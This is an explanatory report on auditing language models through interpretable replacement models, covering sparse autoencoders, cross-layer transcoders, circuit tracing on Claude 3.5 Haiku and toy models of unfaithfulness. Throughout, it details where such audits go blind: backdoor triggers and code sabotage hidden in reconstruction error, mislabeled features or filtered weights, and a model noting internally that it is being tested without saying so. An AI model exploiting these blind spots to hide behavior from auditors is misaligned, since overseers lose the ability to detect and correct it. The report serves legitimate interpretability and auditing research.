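# Auditing an AI model through an interpretable replacement, and what the replacement can miss

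## What a replacement model is and how it can miss a behavior

An audit of an AI model is a systematic search for undesired behaviors or objectives, usually before the developer releases the model. Auditors can question the model itself, and can also study a replacement model, a more readable stand-in that imitates the original's internal activity. Strictly, a replacement model is the original with some of its parts swapped for interpretable ones. More loosely, the term means any interpretable stand-in that auditors study. No stand-in copies the original perfectly. A behavior that is rare or deliberately hidden may lie in the part that the stand-in lacks, in which case even a careful study of the stand-in can miss it.

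### Why auditors look inside, and why neurons are hard to read

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a 2026 publication of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that oversight of advanced AI depends in part on the ability to "audit models for concerning propensities before deployment". The simplest way to audit a model is to send it many prompts and read the answers, but this finds only the behaviors that the prompts happen to bring out. A backdoor, for example, is a behavior that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger, so an auditor who does not know the trigger can read a million harmless answers without finding the backdoor.

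Written reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into sentences during its audit and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not write this down.

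A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The numbers at a given layer and token are the model's activations. Most layers contain a block called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), whose thousands of neurons each output one number per token. On the standard account, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active for several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is called superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

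A single neuron can be hard to interpret when a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts as directions: French text as (1, 0), contracts as (0, 1) and poetry as (0.6, 0.8). Poetry activates both neurons, so someone who watches only the first cannot tell poetry from French. The model can still use this scheme as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

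### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few active features at a time. A feature is one direction or unit in the internal activity that tends to be active for one recognizable concept, and the full set of features that the SAE has learned is its dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, who trained SAEs on three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, write the two steps as follows, for an activation vector x of n numbers:

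encode: f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decode: x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here f(x) lists the activations of m features, with m much larger than n. The function σ sets low values to zero, so that most features stay off. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the rebuilt vector x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. Training minimizes

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖

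The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which either sums the sizes of the feature activations (L1) or counts the active features (L0). He and colleagues used L0, with a σ that keeps values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the dictionary consists of the three directions and the encoder uses the same ones, with no bias terms, a threshold of 4.5 for every feature and λ = 0.1. The activation x = (3.2, 4.1) gives 3.2 for French, 4.1 for contracts and 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 4.1 = 5.2 for poetry. Only poetry passes the threshold. The decoder returns 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16), which leaves an error of (0.08, −0.06), or 0.01 when squared and summed. With one active feature, the loss is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. French and contracts together would have rebuilt x exactly, but with two active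 features the loss would have been 0.2. The loss is lower with poetry alone, so some of the error comes from preferring a shorter, more readable description to an exact one.

The activation (3.2, −2.4) gives 3.2, −2.4 and 0. None of these passes the threshold, so the SAE returns (0, 0). The error is then the whole activation, with a squared length of 16, and no features are active.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but a different target. An SAE reconstructs the vector it receives, whereas the transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) receive the input of an MLP block and predict the block's output, so the reconstruction loss becomes ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖². Because a transcoder describes what a layer does, and not just what it represents, researchers can use it to trace a computation from feature to feature. An earlier feature's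 direct contribution to a later one is its activation times the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product is fixed once training ends. In a blind comparison of 50 random features from each method, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, so the change of target did not make features harder to interpret. A later variant, the cross-layer transcoder, lets a feature write to all later layers.

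### What average fidelity leaves out

Fidelity is how closely the replacement's activations or outputs match the original's. For activations, Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, divide the mean squared error by the error of always predicting the mean activation. A normalized error of 0 means a perfect copy, and 1 means a copy no better than the mean. For outputs, researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the running model and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. A change to the replacement can affect one measure more than the other. He and colleagues found that allowing more active features had only a limited effect on the share of variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions.

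Both measures are averages over ordinary text. He and colleagues trained their SAEs on educational web pages and evaluated them on a held-out tenth of the same sample. Suppose an evaluation of this kind covers 1,000,000 token positions and a trigger occupies 100 of them. The normalized error is 0.10 everywhere else, and on the trigger the replacement fails completely, with an error of 1. If the baseline error is the same at every position, the average is

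(999,900 × 0.10 + 100 × 1.00) / 1,000,000 = 0.10009

Without the trigger, the average error would have been 0.10. Even an error of 10 on the trigger, ten times the error from predicting the mean, would raise the average only to 0.10099. No one would notice either figure in a table of results.

A secret trigger will normally not appear in the evaluation text even once, let alone a hundred times, so the average contains no information about it. The training loss is a similar average, so representing the trigger barely reduces it, while more common concepts compete for the same places in the dictionary.

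### Three ways to miss a behavior

An audit should find the behavior of interest, a specific undesired behavior, if the model has it. That behavior may lie in the *reconstruction error*, the part of the original activity that the replacement does not reproduce. An auditor can measure this error at every token by subtracting the replacement's output from the original, but interpreting it is harder. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the error in open models from Google and Meta and found that it is far from random noise. A simple linear function of the activations typically predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs mostly failed in the same contexts as smaller ones, and in the middle layers one component of the error stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew at a fixed level of sparsity. A larger SAE may therefore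 still miss what a smaller one missed.

The replacement may instead capture the behavior in an *unread or mislabeled feature*. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. At a minute each, one person would need 500,000 hours to look at them all, so auditors sample features, search them by keyword, or have another language model write the labels. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested how much such labels convey. They trained a transcoder on one layer of a small model, Pythia 160M, and had a language model use each feature's written label and the text to predict how active the feature would be. When they ran Pythia using these predictions, it did about as badly as it does with the layer's output set to zero.

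The main cause was labels that fit too many contexts. The transcoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at a time. A predictor that correctly identified 99 percent of the inactive features would still switch on about 320 by mistake, and the actual predictor identified only around 80 percent. Pythia is tiny by current standards, and better labels would improve the predictions. But Ameisen and colleagues also mislabeled features for simple addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they could check every case. They labeled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it actually responded to sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Labels for subtle differences in refusal or deceit can't be checked this way and are unlikely to be more exact.

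Finally, the replacement may reproduce the original's outputs by a *different mechanism*. For example, a model might write sabotaged code whenever a prompt contains either of two phrases that always occur together in the replacement's training text. A replacement that responds only to the first phrase would match the original on all of that text, with no reconstruction error and a correct label on every feature, but it would miss the sabotage on a prompt that contains only the second phrase. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, with their own method, zero error on the training text would not guarantee the same computation, and the replacement could fail badly on unusual inputs. High fidelity therefore does not establish mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the replacement computes its outputs by the same steps as the original. Researchers test for mechanistic faithfulness by perturbing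 both models in the same way and comparing the effects.

### An older dispute about stand-ins

Auditors used transparent copies of opaque models well before anyone trained dictionaries on language models. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) audited risk scores, including COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They could not query the scoring models and had only records of people's scores and later outcomes. So they trained one transparent additive model to mimic the scores and another to predict the actual outcomes, then compared how the two used age, race, prior offenses and other inputs. The method worked where they could check it. On a published formula for weapon possession, the mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 exactly. On a Chicago police score, it gave weight to the eight inputs the police said they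 used and none to eight others.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether their data lacked inputs that the black box used. If a missing input helps to predict the outcome, both transparent models will do worse on the same people, so their errors will correlate. For three of the scores, the correlation was close to zero. For COMPAS, it was between 0.10 and 0.13, and no mimic, however complex, came closer than about 2 points to the score on its 1-to-10 scale. Adding 3,000 people to the training data barely helped, which suggested that the problem was missing inputs more than too little data. This is an early case of auditors using a stand-in's errors to learn what it lacks. However, the test detects a missing input only if that input also predicts real outcomes, so it can miss a hidden behavior's secret trigger, which may not predict them.

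Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected to explaining a black box with a separate model. Rudin argued that an explanation that matched the original everywhere would be the original, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent, and a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong cannot trust it in any of them. Rudin thought a second problem was worse, which is that a copy can predict almost perfectly from different inputs. The news organization ProPublica had fitted a linear model to scores from COMPAS, a tool used in courts, found that race carried weight in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answered that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so COMPAS may use only those.

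Rudin's remedy was to build models that people can read in the first place. In 2026, a group of researchers argued that large language models are already more readable than the standard account of neurons allows. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the sampled cases. Their *Part 2* reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors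 in finetuned models.

An auditor who reads a model's neurons directly doesn't depend on a learned copy, but still relies on labels and on averages that can hide rare behaviors. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of one model's neuron activations at each step, and its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Because that figure is an average over text, a rare behavior that depended on the weak activations could disappear without changing it much. Auditors may also have more neurons to read in larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

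The better reply to Rudin is that a stand-in can be wrong in places and still suggest hypotheses, which the auditor then tests on the original. In Tan and colleagues' view, their method turned up differences that nobody had known to look for and that people could then "check and reason about". Ameisen and colleagues treat findings from their replacement as hypotheses that need experiments on the underlying model. If a feature seems to represent sabotage, the auditor can switch it off in the original (ablation) or add it artificially (steering) and see whether the behavior changes. If it does, the replacement's mistakes elsewhere hardly matter.

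The reply is much weaker when the replacement yields no hypothesis to test. An auditor who wants to conclude that the model is clean then has to argue from coverage, the share of the model's concepts, computations or inputs that the evidence addresses. Rudin's 10 percent objection applies fully to that argument, because a hidden behavior needs only a small part of the model that nobody has read correctly.

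## Circuit tracing and the part of Claude 3.5 Haiku it leaves unexplained

Anthropic researchers published circuit tracing in March 2025. It builds a replacement for a language model and uses that replacement to trace how the model produces its next token on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and measured how much the replacement leaves out.

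### How a cross-layer transcoder reads and writes

For each token, a language model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP blocks process the information at each token separately, and they are the only part of the model that circuit tracing replaces.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has features at every layer. Those at layer ℓ read the residual stream x^ℓ at that layer:

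a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

As in the SAEs described earlier, JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. The CLT then predicts the output of the MLP block at layer ℓ from the features at that layer and at all earlier ones:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

A feature at layer 3 therefore has one set of reading weights and a separate set of writing weights for layer 3 and each later layer. The training loss has the same two parts as a transcoder's, summed over layers.

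Circuits are shorter in the CLT because its features can write to many later layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed them all into features at layer 1. The shorter circuit is easier to read, but it may misrepresent the order of events. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT's graph does not show. If the original model works that way, the CLT reaches the same answer by different steps. Toy models with a known mechanism show that this can happen.

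### Replacing every MLP block at once

The global replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's prediction, while attention runs as usual. Each layer receives activations that the replacement model produced. The CLT was not trained on such activations, so small errors can grow from layer to layer.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the replacement that used it matched the original's most likely next token on 50 percent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled these prompts from ordinary text and, to exclude trivial cases, kept only those where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The figure therefore doesn't apply to text in general, much of which is easy to predict, or to Haiku. An outside replication, Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*,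 reached a similar 59 percent.

Other prompts can give very different rates. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original 98.7 percent of the time on a narrow set of task prompts. An auditor would want the rate on prompts that bring out the behavior of interest, but if the behavior is hidden, nobody has those prompts yet.

The normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 active features per token, and 21.7 percent for Haiku, with an average of 235. Haiku's CLT had three times as many features in total, but its error was still almost twice as large.

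### Why the local replacement matches exactly

Because the global replacement drifts from the original, Ameisen and colleagues study individual prompts with a local replacement model. They run the original on one prompt, record the CLT's error at every layer and token, e^ℓ = y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ, and add this error back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from that run. The attention patterns determine how much each token takes from each earlier token, and the model uses the denominators to rescale the residual stream. After these changes, all activations and outputs match the original exactly.

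This match is no evidence about mechanism, because adding the error term, y − ŷ, to the CLT's output, ŷ, gives y whatever ŷ is. Even a CLT that always returned zero would produce a match, since the error term would supply the whole MLP output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction with ordinary transcoders, notes that the two models behave identically only on the given input because the error terms are specific to it.

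A replacement corrected to match the original on one prompt can still respond differently when the input changes. Suppose the original block doubles its input, y = 2x, and the transcoder has learned ŷ = x + 1. On a prompt where x = 3, the original gives 6 and the transcoder gives 4, so adding an error term of 2 makes the replacement match exactly. If x then rises to 4 and the error term stays fixed, the original gives 8 but the replacement gives 5 + 2 = 7. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it farther away.

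### Attribution graphs and their scores

Freezing attention and normalization has a practical benefit. Between one feature and the next, only linear operations remain, so the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions. Researchers can draw these contributions as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

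A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} adds up all the linear routes from s to t, including those through attention heads. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches an error node ends there. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune it, which typically removes about nine nodes in ten and costs about 20 percent of the behavior explained.

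Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. Both use the absolute size of each edge, rescaled so that the edges into each node sum to 1. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The *completeness score* is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from errors, giving more weight to nodes that influence the output more.

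Suppose a prompt token leads to the output through a chain of four features, and each feature and the output get 90 percent of their input from the previous step and 10 percent from an error node. The completeness score is 0.90, but the replacement score is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59. An auditor who saw only the completeness score could easily overestimate how far back a graph can be followed.

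Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a single example graph, built from a line of patent-office text that ends in "telephone". Per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt, so the replacement score, which is the stricter of the two, varied much more.

Averages are available for open models. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and scored them on 100 prompts, again leaving out trivial predictions. Their best design averaged 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, close to the figures in the chain example. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training CLTs, reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on two much smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

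A graph can score high and still be wrong. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, the design with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active features, which created more paths for influence. Both scores also count a path through features as explained even if the features' labels are wrong or the original model computes the result differently.

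### Perturbing both models

Perturbation gives more direct evidence about mechanism. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features in the original model. They compared these effects with the graph's influence score for each pair of features and found a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Graph influence also predicted the effect on the model's final output better than direct edges or activation size did.

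In another test, they made the same perturbation in the original model and in the local replacement, then compared how the activations changed. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The direction of the change became gradually less accurate, and its size could be very inaccurate, perhaps because of the frozen normalization. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but were slightly less accurate about the direction of the change and worse about its size, so scale alone may not fix the problem.

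Some of the agreement in steering tests follows from how the tests are set up. With attention frozen, fixed weights determine one feature's direct effect on the next, so Ameisen and colleagues describe such edges as "nearly forced to be confirmed". The informative cases are indirect effects, in which feature A changes feature B and B then changes C. Because the researchers also froze the original model's attention patterns, these experiments would not test a mechanism that works by redirecting attention.

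### The obfuscated malware request

Ameisen and colleagues describe a safety-relevant prompt on which their method fails. A user asked Haiku, with scrambled spelling and capitalization, to write an office macro that searches files for passwords. Haiku refused. The attribution graph showed refusal-related features active at the start of the reply, but when the researchers tried to trace these back to the request, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers therefore could not find out how Haiku had recognized the request as harmful.

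The researchers were not surprised by the failure, because the prompt was far from typical text and the CLT was likely to predict the model's activity poorly there. The same will often be true of inputs that matter to an auditor. Training does little to make a CLT represent patterns that are rare in its training text. Ordinary testing and everyday use tend to expose behaviors that ordinary inputs bring out, so the behaviors left for an internal audit to find are disproportionately those that occur on strange inputs, such as jailbreaks or secret triggers. However, a model with a hidden objective might pursue it in ordinary conversations too.

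One experiment suggests that newly added behavior can also end up in the error nodes. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, changed single facts in Google's Gemma 2 2B, for example moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and kept using a CLT trained on the unedited model. Over 20 trials, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related but unedited facts, so an average over general text would probably not have shown the drop.

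The replacement score did not recover even when Friedman and Song fine-tuned their CLT on the edited model's activations over general wiki text. An auditor would normally train a CLT on the model under audit, and this should help. It probably failed here because general text contains little about one edited fact. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of edit, and a CLT may more easily pick up behaviors that come from extensive training.

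The result is also mildly encouraging, because the stricter score dropped where the edit was. An auditor can therefore treat a large error share as a sign that the graph is missing something on a given prompt, but only after trying that prompt.

### Attention, and features that stay off

Even a CLT with no error would leave out part of the model. Because the method freezes attention patterns, a graph shows what information moves from one token to another but not why.

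In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt", and Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" token, which is true but explains almost nothing. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but omits the step in which the model recognizes 1945 as correct.

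Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap four months later. An attention head compares the token that is looking for information (the query) with each token that might supply it (the key). Before the final scaling, the score is

score = x_q^T W_QK x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two tokens. If SAEs write each stream as a sum of features plus an error, the product expands into a list of feature pairs, each with its own contribution. In the Aunt Sally case, "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the earlier "Sally" proved essential. When the researchers removed them from the comparison in the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

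The researchers also used the method to study how Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. They found that some attention heads respond when a stated property fits the object and others respond when it does not. Replacing yellow with red in the input to these heads changed the answer to "No". The researchers had instead expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the color in the question.

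In the multiple-choice case, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to the option where "correct answer" features are active. They could not work out in detail how the model computes those features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. To attribute each edge to particular heads, their new method uses SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so attributions through the MLP blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study. They had also tried replacing attention with interpretable parts, but this accumulated more error, and error nodes dominated the graphs.

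Other groups have continued the work on attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which replaces a layer's attention heads with a much larger set of simpler ones, only a few of which are active per token. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs built with this combination for Qwen3-1.7B, including the feature pairs that explain why a unit attends to a token. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues split the space in which heads compare tokens into a few interpretable components, without needing a full replacement for the layer.

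Graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though a feature's inactivity can cause a behavior. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are suppressed when a question is about a familiar person. To explain a confident false answer, a researcher has to ask why these features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, and looking at features active for either name. If a trigger worked by switching off a model's refusal features, the graph for the triggered prompt would omit them too. An auditor would need a second prompt, without the trigger, to notice that they were missing.

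### Better replacements since 2025

Some newer work tries to stop errors from compounding when researchers replace several layers at once. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, start from the fact that much of a layer's activation is carried forward from earlier layers. They fit a linear map with a constant from one selected layer to the next, and train the later SAE only on what the map misses:

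r = h_later − (A h_earlier + c)

In use, each residualized SAE (ReSAE) subtracts from its input the map's prediction based on the *reconstructed* earlier layer. This cancels upstream errors that spread through the linear relationship, so the SAE's input is closer to its training data.

Poduval and colleagues replaced four to seven of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers. With ordinary SAEs, the model's cross-entropy loss rose by 1.591 to 2.371, depending on the spacing of the layers. With ReSAEs it rose by 0.743 to 1.093, roughly half as much. If these figures are in nats, the usual unit, the smallest rise with ReSAEs means that the correct token's probability fell to a little under half its former value, as a geometric average. When each ReSAE instead received activations from an unmodified run, the loss rose by only 0.026 to 0.058. Most of the remaining damage therefore comes from errors that pass between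 layers.

On Pythia 1.4B, ordinary SAEs did better than ReSAEs in multi-layer replacement when few features could be active, and they usually did better at removing a spurious association without harming the main task. ReSAEs are also SAEs, while circuit tracing needs transcoders, so the gain may not carry over.

Zhuo and colleagues designed a CLT that fixes the total number of active features per token and lets training decide how to divide them among layers. It left 27.07 percent of the variance unexplained, while a design based on Anthropic's recipe left 32.17 percent unexplained despite using more active features. With an equal number of features at every layer, the unexplained share exceeded 40 percent in layers 15 to 19 of 36, and the flexible design lowered it there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues found the more abstract features in the middle layers, so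 the average hides a weakness in a part of the model that an auditor would especially want to understand.

Enlarging the dictionary reduces the unexplained share slowly. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, doubling the number of features reduced the share by about 11 percent of its value. If that trend continued well beyond the range they tested, halving the share would take about 76 times as many features.

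Better reconstruction also does not guarantee a more faithful mechanism. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLP blocks they imitate. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In a middle-to-late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Features that closely copied a single neuron accounted for nearly all of this agreement, and the remaining features alone reached about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a dictionary of a million features twice from different random starting points, and only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run.

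They also looked briefly at two small open CLTs. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, which they take as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The test covers only small changes around a given input, so it does not show that larger interventions would fail.

### What interventions can and cannot find

To address all these gaps, Ameisen and colleagues test hypotheses from a graph on the original model. For example, when Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The approximate size stayed the same, but the last digit became that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92. The experiments supported the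 separate paths but not every detail.

These tests are coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activity because switching them off changed the output too little. The tests are still good evidence that a model uses a particular mechanism on a particular prompt.

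An intervention can't reveal a mechanism that no graph has displayed. If a researcher removes an error node and the output changes, this shows that the missing part matters, but not how it works. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that removing the residual-stream error nodes from circuits built from SAEs severely disrupts the model. An attribution graph also starts from an output that someone has already observed. The researchers saw Haiku refuse, so they knew which features to trace back from. An auditor whose prompts never bring out a hidden behavior has no such output to start from.

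Reading the replacement's weights directly, without any prompt, might seem to avoid this problem. For each pair of features, Ameisen and colleagues calculate a virtual weight V_ij, the strength of the direct connection from feature i to feature j. Many large virtual weights turn out to be interference between features that are never active together. One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features occur together in a sample of text:

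V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

Here E is an average over the sample. The filter makes the connections much easier to interpret, but it would remove the one an auditor is looking for. Suppose feature i detects a secret trigger and feature j promotes sabotage. In a sample without the trigger, a_i is always zero, so the filtered weight is zero however large V_ij is.

Without the filter, the connection would remain but be surrounded by interference. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features of the 18-layer model and examined their connections over about 150 million tokens. Even among the strongest millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. They could not be sure that these connections were interference, because the sampled text might not have included cases that use them.

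## Toy models in which the replacement uses a different mechanism

Ameisen and colleagues could perturb a replacement and its original in the same way and compare the effects, but they had no independent knowledge of the steps in the original's computation. Researchers in that position can find out only indirectly whether an attribution graph shows a different path from the one the model uses. A toy model avoids this problem because researchers choose the computation themselves, sometimes by setting every weight by hand. They then train a transcoder on the toy model and check whether it recovers that computation.

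Low error is weak evidence that a replacement uses the same mechanism as the original model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studied a transformer whose MLP units write in known directions. The transcoder had a normalized error of only 0.01, but the directions its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE did worse, with an average similarity of 0.465.

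### A transcoder that memorizes a repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied a one-layer network that returns the absolute value of each number in a list. Two neurons per number are enough:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If x_i is 0.7, the two neurons output 0.7 and 0, and if x_i is −0.7, they output 0 and 0.7. The network handles each number separately and has no special response to any particular list.

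Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, first trained a transcoder on random lists in which each number was either zero or somewhere between −1 and 1. It learned the two-neuron solution almost exactly. Olah then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again in the training data. When p made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature, which adds this to the output:

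p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The product p·x is the sum of the first three numbers. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. When the input is p, the sum is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and it writes 1 to each of the first three outputs, which is correct. If only one of those three numbers is nonzero, the sum is at most 1 and the feature stays off. Olah calls this a datapoint feature.

Memorizing the repeated datapoint p lowers the training loss because it reduces the sparsity penalty. With the two-neuron solution, p activates three features, one for each nonzero number, but a single datapoint feature can produce the same output. If p makes up 5 percent of the data, using the datapoint feature lowers the average number of active features per input by 0.1. Olah found that memorization requires both repetition and pressure toward sparsity, and that its extent depends on the product of the two.

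The extra feature also distorts the ordinary features for the first three numbers. These now have to stay off on p, and in Olah's transcoder they had rotated to do so. To illustrate with simpler weights than Olah's, let the feature for x₁ read x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃, and let the features for x₂ and x₃ follow the same pattern. All three give 0 on p, and the transcoder still returns (0.9, 0, 0) correctly. But for (0.8, 0.6, 0) it returns (0.5, 0.2, 0), while the original returns the list unchanged.

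An auditor could easily mistake a datapoint feature for a detector of a backdoor's trigger, because both would respond to one specific input and produce one specific output. Real models do memorize some text, so an auditor can't dismiss every such feature as an artifact of training the transcoder. In the toy model, Olah could tell that the datapoint features were artifacts only because he knew the original had none.

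### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of responses to small input changes. Near p, a small change in x₁ should affect only y₁. The datapoint feature reads the sum of three inputs and writes to three outputs, so the same change affects all three. The transcoder and the original therefore have different Jacobians at p even though their outputs there are identical. Olah added a penalty on the difference to the training loss:

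‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Computing full Jacobians for a large model would take a great deal of processing, so Olah instead multiplied the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder by a random vector v and penalized ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖². On average, this equals the squared difference between the full Jacobians, up to a constant factor. The penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the ordinary features for the first three numbers remained slightly rotated.

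The Jacobian-matching penalty has known weaknesses. A transcoder can lower it artificially with features that have large weights and very negative biases, which change the Jacobian while barely activating. In a model with superposition, an exact match may not be desirable. A concept spread over ten neurons should produce one large effect in the Jacobian and about nine small ones, which come from the other concepts that those neurons help to represent. A readable replacement should leave out the small effects. Olah asked readers to treat all of this as they would preliminary results from a colleague at a lab meeting. The penalty also checks only small changes around the training inputs, so it is a weak test for a trigger far from any of them.

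In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Jacobians in a real model, the 18-layer one from the circuit-tracing work, and found that the match seemed to get worse as transcoders grew. The mismatch arises partly because each active feature reads one direction and writes one direction, so a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions.

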